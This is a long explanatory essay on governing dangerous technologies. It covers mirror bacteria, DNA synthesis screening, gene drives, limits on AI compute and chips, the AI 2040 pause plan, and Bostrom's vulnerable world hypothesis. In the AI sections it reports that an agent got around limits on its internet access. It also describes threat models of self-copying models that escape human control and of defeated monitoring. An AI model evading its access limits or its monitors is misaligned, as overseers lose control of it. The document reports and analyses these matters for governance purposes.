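Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. It might escape immune systems and the viruses that kill bacteria, because both recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules.

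Nobody has made a mirror bacterium. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that a group of scientists published a warning in Science in December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report. They judged that the ability to build a mirror bacterium was "at least a decade away". Building one had been a long-term goal for several of them until the analysis changed their minds. According to UNIAN's *"Дзеркальні бактерії" можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі*, the 38 scientists asked funders to refuse such work without strong evidence that it was safe. They wanted research on single mirror molecules to continue, because these break down slowly in the body and could make long-lasting drugs.

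The danger is uncertain. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, and British government advisers note that its reversed molecules might also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. But scientists can't settle the question by experiment without making such a bacterium. Researchers at Asilomar could start with strict rules and relax them as results proved harmless, whereas a mirror-life experiment that went wrong might be impossible to undo.

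The research institute RAND based its 2026 strategy on this difference. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, RAND argued that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists. It said they should start with China, because starting with a bloc of American allies might provoke the rivalry the bloc was meant to prevent. RAND also rejected secrecy, because the materials and skills are available around the world.

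No treaty bans making mirror organisms, and so far scientists and officials have mostly held meetings and issued warnings. Euro2day's *Βακτήρια-καθρέφτες απειλούν να εξαφανίσουν τη ζωή στη Γη* reports that researchers at the Institut Pasteur in Paris called for international action in June 2025. KZ24 reports that the UN secretary-general's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that the consequences could be catastrophic, and that specialists met again in Singapore that September. An American policy on dangerous research from July 2026 mentions mirror organisms, according to РБК-Україна's *Дзеркальне життя*.

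This restraint has required little sacrifice, because nobody can yet build a mirror bacterium and useful mirror molecules are still allowed. Society would give up more if governments also restricted mirror ribosomes. A ribosome is the part of a cell that assembles proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror drugs far faster than chemists can. It would also be a direct step towards a mirror cell. Any agreement will have to specify whether to allow work on mirror ribosomes.

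### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories order DNA online much as they order chemicals. Gammack, whose own company makes synthetic DNA, wants the government to regulate the industry. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he describes how a careful supplier screens orders. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. These checks cost money, delay some orders and sometimes mean turning a buyer away, so a supplier that skips them may win the sale.

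For decades these checks were voluntary in the United States. The suppliers' association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, agreed on a common procedure, but no authority enforced it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the move away from voluntary checks to support from both parties, companies that wanted clear rules, and a series of alarming incidents. In 2006, for example, a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the buyer.

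The Biden administration tied federal grants to screening in 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days, and they took eighteen months. The new policy, issued on 5 November 2026, comes fully into force in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main terms:

- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers.
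- Those suppliers must verify their customers, check orders of 50 or more DNA letters with software that a federal standards agency has tested, and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that approved software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under tested conditions.
- Violators can lose their funding at once and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

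The policy doesn't bind companies, private laboratories or individuals who take no federal money. They carry out an estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A later administration could also rewrite the policy without asking Congress.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) reports that biosecurity experts welcomed the new US rules on synthetic DNA, but with reservations. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought they would make misuse harder but criticised the minimum sequence length for checks. Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that the standards agency would get enough money to do so much so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules leave out machines already in use, since manufacturers are free to decide whether to buy them back.

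Europe has less binding law. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* found no mandatory screening system across the EU and no binding global standard. The proposed European Biotech Act includes biosecurity safeguards, but by mid-2026 it had not yet received formal scrutiny in Parliament and Council, according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*. British guidance from October 2024 asks suppliers to verify every customer's identity and update the information every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

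| Place | Position in late 2026 | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, fully in force from October 2027 | Recipients of federal life-science money, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| European Union | Biotech Act proposed, not yet law | Nobody under a common EU screening rule |
| United Kingdom | National guidance since October 2024 | Nobody by law, though the guidance addresses all suppliers and users |

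The share of the market that suppliers screen is hard to determine. The consortium has long claimed that its members have about 80 per cent of the world's gene-making capacity, but this is the industry's own estimate, and it counts companies that have promised to screen, whether or not they do it well. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) set a target for 2030 that more than 80 per cent of companies would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want criminals to remain unsure which suppliers are lax, so the public may never see a precise figure.

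Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. The Senate version would have the Secretary of Commerce require gene suppliers to screen, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June 2026 DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of a legal requirement, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support suggests that their worry about being undercut by careless rivals is genuine. They may also favour a requirement because large firms can absorb the cost of screening more easily than small competitors. Hopkins lists industry capture of the regulator among the risks.

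Hopkins expects that American rules may also lead foreign suppliers to screen their orders, without waiting for a treaty, to keep access to American customers. But they would have less reason to screen what they sell at home.

### Gene drives and releases into nature

An animal normally passes on one of its two copies of each gene, so an edit carried on one copy reaches about half its offspring. A gene drive reaches nearly all of them. It contains the instructions for a CRISPR cut, and when an animal inherits the drive from one parent, CRISPR cuts the matching chromosome from the other. The cell repairs the break by copying the drive across, so the animal then has the drive on both chromosomes.

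The effect compounds quickly. If a drive makes up a share q of the copies of a gene in a population, its share in the next generation is

1 − (1 − q)².

A gene drive that starts at a frequency of 1 per cent reaches 2 per cent after one generation, nearly 4 after two and more than 99 after nine. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay at about 1 per cent. These figures assume random mating, perfect copying and no harm to the carriers. Real drives spread less effectively, partly because some animals develop mutations that block the cut. But mosquitoes can go through nine generations within a year.

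The main reason to want a gene drive is to fight malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young African children. A drive could make the mosquitoes that carry malaria infertile or unable to transmit it. But the drive could also cross borders without anyone's permission, and nobody could be sure of recalling it.

In 2018 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, which include almost every country except the United States, turned down a moratorium. They asked governments to assess each release separately and to seek the consent of communities it might affect. In October 2025 members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, a body of governments and conservation groups, narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species and adopted a policy of judging each case on its merits. Neither decision has the force of a national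 ban.

Releasing genetically modified mosquitoes effectively depends on permission from the country where the release would take place. In August 2025 the military government of Burkina Faso suspended Target Malaria, a research project that had just released some there. Those mosquitoes didn't contain a gene drive, and no team has announced releasing one into the wild. If a drive worked as hoped, each year of delay could lead to many thousands of deaths. But nobody has shown that a drive would work that well, and a failed release could turn African governments against later attempts.

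Crops are easier to govern, because farmers buy the seed and most varieties don't spread far by themselves. European restrictions on them have had drawbacks. In 2012 the chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina, blaming a lack of acceptance in Europe. The EU is now loosening its rules. In June 2026 Parliament adopted rules that make it easier to market some gene-edited plants (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026).

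The European Commission proposed giving certain modified microorganisms permits that never expire. EU governments want to limit the first permit to ten years, according to National Law Review's *Council of the EU Agrees on Mandate on Measures to Advance Biotechnology* (2026). A fixed review date is a sensible answer to the problem NIH had in the 1970s, when rules were hard to change even after the evidence changed.

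### Which controls survive cheaper equipment

Funding conditions control research best when the work is expensive and a public agency pays for it. NIH could enforce the Asilomar rules in universities because they needed its grants. In July 2026, American officials used funding in the same way when they banned federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* notes that institutions must now review all their life-science projects, including those nobody suspects of involving such work, and that some foreign partnerships have become impossible. These requirements place a heavy burden on harmless research. They also have little effect on the embryo-editing start-ups, which don't need government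 money.

Journals have less power, because they usually receive a paper after the work is done. He Jiankui announced his results without a journal article. When Science and Nature published two disputed bird flu studies in 2012, after months of argument, the experiments were long over. Editors can still deny scientists prestige that would help their careers, but that would not matter to someone planning an attack.

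Licensing remains effective when the final step takes place where regulators can see it. Creating a gene-edited baby requires parents, doctors and a clinic, however cheap the editing becomes, and a regulator can inspect the clinic. But licensing also causes delays. The European Commission partly blames slow approvals for a fall in the EU's share of commercial clinical trials from about 22 per cent in 2013 to 12 per cent in 2023, while China's share rose from 5 to 18 per cent. Some of that shift would have happened anyway as Chinese companies grew.

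Control through suppliers is the most exposed to falling prices. It works now because most laboratories find it easier to order DNA than to make it. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* warns that benchtop machines may become far more capable and accessible, and proposes building checks into the machines and extending those checks to the chemicals the machines use. As far as Monrad and colleagues can tell, nobody works full-time on securing these machines. They also expect AI to make many current screening methods inadequate unless suppliers improve them, and admit that screening may prove less robust than they had hoped.

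They would add checks at other points, such as contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens, and report signs of misuse to the police. Gronvall would also spend more on vaccines and on preparing hospitals. Both would help in a natural outbreak too, and would still be useful if every control on DNA had failed.

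## Can the spread of AI be governed?

Laboratories can buy DNA from many suppliers or make it with a machine they buy, but nobody can yet build frontier AI that easily. Developers need chips that only a few factories can produce and data centers that use as much electricity as a power station generates. Governments therefore have several opportunities to control a model before it is built, but very few once the public has downloaded its weights.

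### From chip-making machines to users

The supply chain starts with the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export these machines, and the government has not let it sell any to China. This control would weaken if another country learned to build the machines or found a way to make good chips without them. *The Closing Window* describes a new way of making chips as unlikely in the near term, because such methods have taken decades to mature.

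Only a few companies design AI chips, such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and only a few factories can make them (Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing Plan A*, 2026). Governments can license each sale, register buyers, or require chips that stop working unless they report their location. These measures don't cover the ordinary chips that companies have already sold. Smugglers leave no sales records, and a government that expects a worldwide ban has a reason to stockpile chips before the ban starts.

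Data centres need building permits and grid connections, so local authorities have power over them too. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 per cent of its total value. In July 2026 New York imposed a one-year moratorium on very large new data centres, according to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*. But companies can build elsewhere. A year's delay would drop the United States from first to fifth in Carnegie's ranking of host countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A local moratorium may therefore shift computing power to other places more than it reduces the total.

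Governments can also control training by making developers report large training runs, testing the resulting models, or banning runs above a set size. These rules become less effective if developers learn to split a run among many small sites or get the same result with less computation. Limits on training also don't stop developers from making an existing model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers.

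A company that keeps a model's weights to itself can refuse dangerous requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, and a government can order it to. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred "any foreign national" from using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. *Anthropic’s AI shutdown and the risk to Canada’s data centres* reports that Anthropic couldn't separate its foreign users from its American ones quickly enough, so it switched the model off for everyone. The order was crude but took effect at once, which no government could achieve with an open-weight model.

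### Before and after the weights are out

Training a model takes far more computation than using it to write an answer. Using a model only requires it to make predictions, but training also adjusts its weights. By a common engineering rule of thumb, each fragment of text therefore takes about three times as much computation in training as in use. Training a model on 20 trillion fragments takes about as much computation as writing 60 trillion fragments, or 60 billion answers of a thousand fragments each.

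Developers train a frontier model on 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window*, because using far fewer would take decades. Once trained, the model can run on a single cluster of only a few chips. A company that serves millions of customers needs many such clusters, but someone with one harmful purpose may not.

The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training also spreads copies across many chips and saves earlier versions. A developer that deleted every copy of a dangerous model therefore couldn't prove it to a rival government. If the developer had shared the weights with only a few partners, the authorities might still stop further spread, but they could never be sure they had succeeded.

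Inspectors need access to a limited number of large sites to control training, but they would need access to every place with a few good chips to control a model after its release. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so governments have little time to act before open models catch up with a new closed one.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

*The Closing Window* asks what could stop governments from restraining AI if they later decided that they had to. Its author is Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He assumes a regime based on a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who also work at MIRI. It has five main parts:

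- States ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computation.
- Owners move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and factories send new chips only to those centres.
- Monitoring equipment checks that nobody is using the chips for banned training.
- States restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work on training across scattered sites.
- Rival states inspect one another.

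People could keep using existing models, because Barnett assumes that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. He lists fifteen developments, or "pathways", that could make such a regime much harder or impossible to run, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse.

| Group | Pathways | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments lose track of existing chips; they lose track of new production; someone defeats the monitoring | None |
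| The training limit | Developers train across scattered sites; algorithms become more efficient; new kinds of AI appear, or models gain ability by reasoning longer; research restrictions fail | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI or longer reasoning |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases one; someone releases one that can survive and copy itself without people | All three |
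| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI; AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody credibly threatens violators; the balance of power changes or war breaks out | None |

All five pathways arise because people can't take back knowledge or copies. A government can replace faulty monitoring equipment and may persuade a reluctant rival to accept inspectors, but it can't make researchers forget a better algorithm. The pathways also reinforce one another. If research restrictions fail, for example, algorithms improve, and inspectors then have to watch smaller clusters.

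These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he has no data on how often each kind of loss can be reversed. His conclusions also depend on a broad definition of a catastrophically dangerous model, which includes any model that can cause a catastrophe, can substantially help to build another model that can, or could be modified to do either. It is hard to be confident that no existing model meets this definition. Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return lie, and he concludes that governments should act early. That is reasonable if early measures impose little burden, but the same uncertainty means that a government could take precautions it doesn't need, or take them too late.

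### How better algorithms erode a fixed limit

*The Closing Window* gives estimates that training becomes between 3 and 60 times more efficient each year. A 3-fold gain lets developers reach the same level of ability with a third of the computation.

Suppose that a dangerous model would take 1,000 times as much computation as the law allows. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, then after t years the model takes 1,000 / g^t times the legal limit. It fits under the limit when

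t = log 1,000 / log g.

If the model's requirements fall 3-fold a year, it needs 333 times the limit after one year and 111 times after two, and it fits within the limit after 6.3 years. If they fall 60-fold a year, it needs 17 times the limit after one year and fits after 1.7 years. Making the limit ten times stricter would delay that point by 2.1 years in the slow case but by less than seven months in the fast one. To still have the original safety margin after three years, regulators would have to make the limit 27 times stricter in the slow case and 216,000 times stricter in the fast one.

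A training run that needs 100,000 chips today could be done in the same time on a single chip after ten and a half years if the number needed falls 3-fold a year, or after less than three years if it falls 60-fold a year. At that point inspectors could no longer find the run by looking for large data centres.

These figures are not a forecast, since a 60-fold gain may not last even two years. A limit on computation might also slow the gains, because researchers need computation to test their ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists this need among the features that would help governments enforce limits on research, along with the small number of people who can currently advance the frontier. It catalogues 28 kinds of mechanism for checking compliance. Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly, and thinks a government would struggle to recruit top scientists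 into a secret programme unnoticed. Both ideas would be much less useful if AI systems could do the research.

### The case against such a regime

MIRI favours restraint. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) calls a worldwide halt "the most credible path to avoiding human extinction". It rates a halt as low on three of four major risks and medium on the fourth, the risk that the world gets stuck under a bad regime. Each of the three alternatives it considers gets at least one "high". MIRI expects that advanced AI would escape human control by default, and readers who doubt this would rate the options differently. Barnett's fifteen pathways don't depend on that expectation, however, and a sceptic could cite them as reasons why the regime would fail.

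One objection to limiting the spread of AI is that the limits would themselves do harm. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would delay AI's benefits, cause losses on financial markets and mean giving up America's lead. Barnett says that the steps he recommends for now would cost relatively little. But one of those steps is to restrict small buyers from purchasing AI chips directly, so that they rent computing power over the internet instead. A university or a company in a poor country would then depend on a foreign supplier that could cut it off, as Anthropic's foreign customers were cut off from Fable 5. Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns* that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing out on it. More than a hundred countries have joined none of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while seven rich countries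 have joined all of them.

An agreement to limit AI training would be hard to verify. Monitoring equipment would have to distinguish training from ordinary use and withstand attacks by governments, and Barnett says that work on it has not got beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Without trusted equipment, states might have to let rivals see everything that runs on their chips, or switch the chips off. Inspectors would also want to visit military sites. Such inspections aren't out of the question, since the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but those inspectors were counting missiles and didn't have to work out what a computer was calculating. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred policies, but the number of proposed methods doesn't show that any of them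 works.

The objection I would expect to last longest concerns power.

Gathering the world's AI chips into a few monitored sites would let the companies and governments that run those sites decide who may use the chips. Companies already hold much of that power. Chesterman notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, argue that attempts to stop its spread would concentrate the market further and create single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient to misuse. Their approach suits harms that people can recover from, such as fraud, but is much less reassuring for an engineered pandemic.

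### What governments and companies have tried

Nobody has set up anything like Barnett's regime. Most binding rules so far concern chips, disclosure or access, while the promises to slow development are voluntary.

| Measure | Force | What it touches |
|---|---|---|
| US controls on chip exports, since 2022 | Binding | Development abroad, diffusion |
| EU rules for general-purpose models, enforceable since August 2026 | Binding | Development, diffusion |
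| California's frontier AI law, since January 2026, and New York's, from January 2027 | Binding | Development |
| New York's data-centre moratorium, 2026 | Binding for a year | Development, use |
| US order on Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Binding | Use |
| US review of frontier models, June 2026 | Voluntary | Development, diffusion |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Development |
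| US-China AI dialogue, September 2026 | Voluntary | Nothing directly so far |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026, and the pledges that followed | Voluntary | Development |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, dropped in February 2026 | Voluntary | Development |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses, August and September 2026 | Voluntary | Development, and diffusion in one case |

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has tightened and relaxed the rules several times since. The controls have not kept Chinese companies far behind. In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Faster, Please! puts at about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until that June. The controls may still have slowed Chinese companies, since nobody can observe how good their models would be with unlimited chips. The controls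 also help keep chip production concentrated, which any later agreement would depend on.

The European Commission has had the strongest legal powers over developers since August 2026. It can demand documents, test a general-purpose model, order a company to withdraw it from the EU market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. EU law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, but this fixed threshold is already becoming less reliable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was above it, while gpt-oss-120b, which scores higher, is below it. The Commission can designate such a model individually, but it has to notice the model first. The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028.

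California's law makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's law will do much the same. Neither law limits what a company may build. The federal government formally requires less. An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review of frontier models, as Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* explains. The Fable 5 order came later the same month, so companies can't assume that the government won't intervene just because the review is voluntary.

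Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but no court can enforce it. That month the American and Chinese governments also agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but neither government accepted any limit on development.

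Anthropic's record shows how competition weakens a safety promise. The company had pledged to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it changed the policy so that it does not have to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, the one step it could take alone, and OpenAI promised to do the same.

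OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work that summer. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped more training in September, when an agent got around the limits on its internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses are good evidence that leading companies can halt expensive work at short notice. But each company decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume, and nothing required its rivals to pause too.

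A country that leads in AI and stops alone may have more time than it thinks before a rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because it initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's ideas, and that share shrinks as the gap closes. The 81 per cent comes from fitting the model to a scenario, and nobody has measured it. Gan also finds that if the follower keeps racing, some rules that reduce the leader's own risk of catastrophe raise the risk for the world, because the follower can catch up late, when AI models are most powerful.

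### The AI 2040 deal

The most detailed plan for a coordinated slowdown is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its proposal, called Plan A, is meant to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) from 2030 to 2040.

Under Plan A, the United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones through sales records. They move the chips to data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect, and all training of new models stops while they negotiate. Training then resumes under a limit on capability, which the two countries raise together. In 2035 they stop raising it at the level of top human experts, and for about five years they use systems at that level to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

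Companies would have to publish their algorithms so that each country could see what the other was doing, but they would not publish their models' weights. *AI 2040*, as quoted in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, gives two reasons for withholding the weights. Users can easily remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and a secret project could use the weights to build superintelligence. By the scenario's default forecast, going from AI at the level of top experts to superintelligence would take only two months.

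To deter cheating, each country would build its new data centres where its rival could seize them, with China's in Canada and America's in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, each would destroy its own chips rather than let the other side take them. The group calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction.

The group prefers this to a complete halt because it doubts that a halt would last. It cites the START nuclear treaties, which ended after about thirty years, and thinks even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so. The race would then resume, perhaps in worse conditions. The group concedes that a halt would be better if the deal were stable and if more capable AI did little to help safety research. That is its main difference with MIRI.

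Some chips would stay hidden. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten that the group expects to trace 98.5 per cent of them. It calculates that a country using the remaining 1.5 per cent in secret would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That estimate deserves more scrutiny than the 98.5 per cent, because a country with 10 million chips could hide 150,000, more than Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model today. Alexander also says the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready, and *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists refitting data centres so that they can only run models, not train them, as still in progress.

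Tom Davidson raises a more serious problem in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. Both countries keep building data centres while the deal holds, so if it fails, they can race much faster than before. He adds that the published algorithms would also help a country that cheats, since it could immediately use every method the two governments had banned as too dangerous. The plan's answer is to destroy the chips, but this would have to work in the middle of a crisis.

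In Gan's model of a similar problem, nobody trains stronger AI during the pause, but computing power doubles every six months, so a country that starts cheating later catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months at the start and only 5.74 months after two years. As the time to respond shrinks, each country has to spend more on monitoring to deter the other. After 18.9 months, monitoring costs them more than the agreement is worth. Joint safety research extends this to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8, but Plan A's pause is meant to last 60. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the exact dates mean little. The mechanism is more convincing, and it suggests that a long pause would also need a limit on the number of chips.

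Other critics doubt that the plan is politically feasible. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that an American president can't simply reorganise privately owned laboratories and data centres, because Congress, the courts and the states all have a say, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan has no procedure for making decisions. The two governments would need one whenever they disagreed about raising the ceiling or banning an algorithm.

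Faster, Please! calls the plan's economics absurd because the plan has the economy growing by 50 per cent in 2032 and by an average of 100 per cent a year through 2037. Lower growth wouldn't make chips harder to trace, but it would leave less wealth to share with the countries and workers whose support the deal needs. In the scenario, America also makes only good choices while China pursues its own interests, so we can't infer from it whether an American government would agree to the deal.

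## Can they be governed without mass surveillance?

Inspecting chip factories and DNA suppliers intrudes on very few people's privacy. Suleyman fears that such controls won't be enough, and that governments will have to choose between risking disaster and watching everyone. Nick Bostrom makes the most careful argument that governments could face this choice.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or bring both benefits and harms. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white and grey balls but no black one, which he attributes to luck.

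Nick Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. The physicists who discovered this would want to keep it secret, but they would have to explain why to persuade their colleagues to stop publishing, which would spread the secret. If a government closed the physics departments, the expelled students would wonder what the danger was, and some would work it out. No one could collect all the glass and metal in the world either. Before long, hundreds of people would each destroy a city out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity.

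The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic condition has three features:

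- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

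He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people cause it | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Preventive policing in every country |
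| 2a | Powerful actors gain a strong incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many people each do slight damage for their own benefit | Global warming several times worse than the real thing | Global governance |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even careful, cooperating people miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution from everyone who could use it |

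Experts do make the kind of mistake that Type 0 involves. Scientists predicted that an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954 would yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 megatons because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

Mass surveillance is mainly a remedy for Type 1. Bostrom counts a race to build superintelligent AI as a possible Type 2a case, because competition could push a developer to launch a system before it is safe. Governments could monitor every citizen and still race each other to build it. He thinks stronger domestic surveillance might even worsen conflict between states, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that could effectively tax, conscript and persuade their people.

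### What it would take to watch everyone

For Type 1, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer system. If the system detects suspicious activity, an officer at a monitoring station looks at the recording and can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name as a reminder of how a government might use such a system.

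He calculates that if the tags cost about $140 per person per year, an illustrative figure, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of its output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the bill would have been about $1.1 trillion. That was slightly more than 1 per cent of world output at market exchange rates and less than 1 per cent after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries, so money would not be the main obstacle on either measure.

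False alarms would be a bigger problem. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide. If the software caught all 8,000 but also flagged one innocent person in a thousand each year, police would have to investigate about eight million innocent people, a thousand for every person correctly flagged.

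Bostrom claims only that there is a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh, and he leaves open whether the world should build this system. He warns that despots could use surveillance to prevent rebellion and that majorities could use it to suppress unpopular ways of life. If a harmful ideology took hold in a world government, that government might never let anyone try an alternative.

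### The premise behind the choice

If a Type 1 technology existed and only universal monitoring could stop its misuse, societies would face the choice Suleyman describes between catastrophe without monitoring and the risk of dystopia with it. This premise requires that one person or small group, anywhere, can cause mass destruction, that nobody can deny them the means beforehand, and that nobody can defend against the attack well enough to prevent a catastrophe. If any of these is false, governments have an alternative to watching everyone.

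A more damaging attack can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. Bostrom imagines a world where five semi-skilled people could make one crude nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. The premise is therefore most plausible for engineered pandemics.

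The presenter at the seminar that alarmed Suleyman said that anyone with graduate-level training in biology, or an enthusiasm for learning online, could now make DNA at home, according to the extracts in Principus' *Mustafa Suleyman, Michael Bhaskar*. But making DNA is only one step towards making a virus, and very few novices finished the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The trial is evidence against the idea that a lone beginner could make a virus today, but it is much less reassuring about small trained teams. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain biological and nuclear weapons.

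### Watching suppliers

DNA screening and chip monitoring don't involve watching most people, and Bostrom recommends similar measures as partial protection. He proposes having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, so that nobody could simply buy a synthesis machine, and checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories.

Controls on DNA suppliers could still be much better. The Institute for Progress had a short fragment of the Ebola virus genome delivered to a shared office, and nobody asked any questions. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, its report, presents supplier controls as a way to gain time to build defences.

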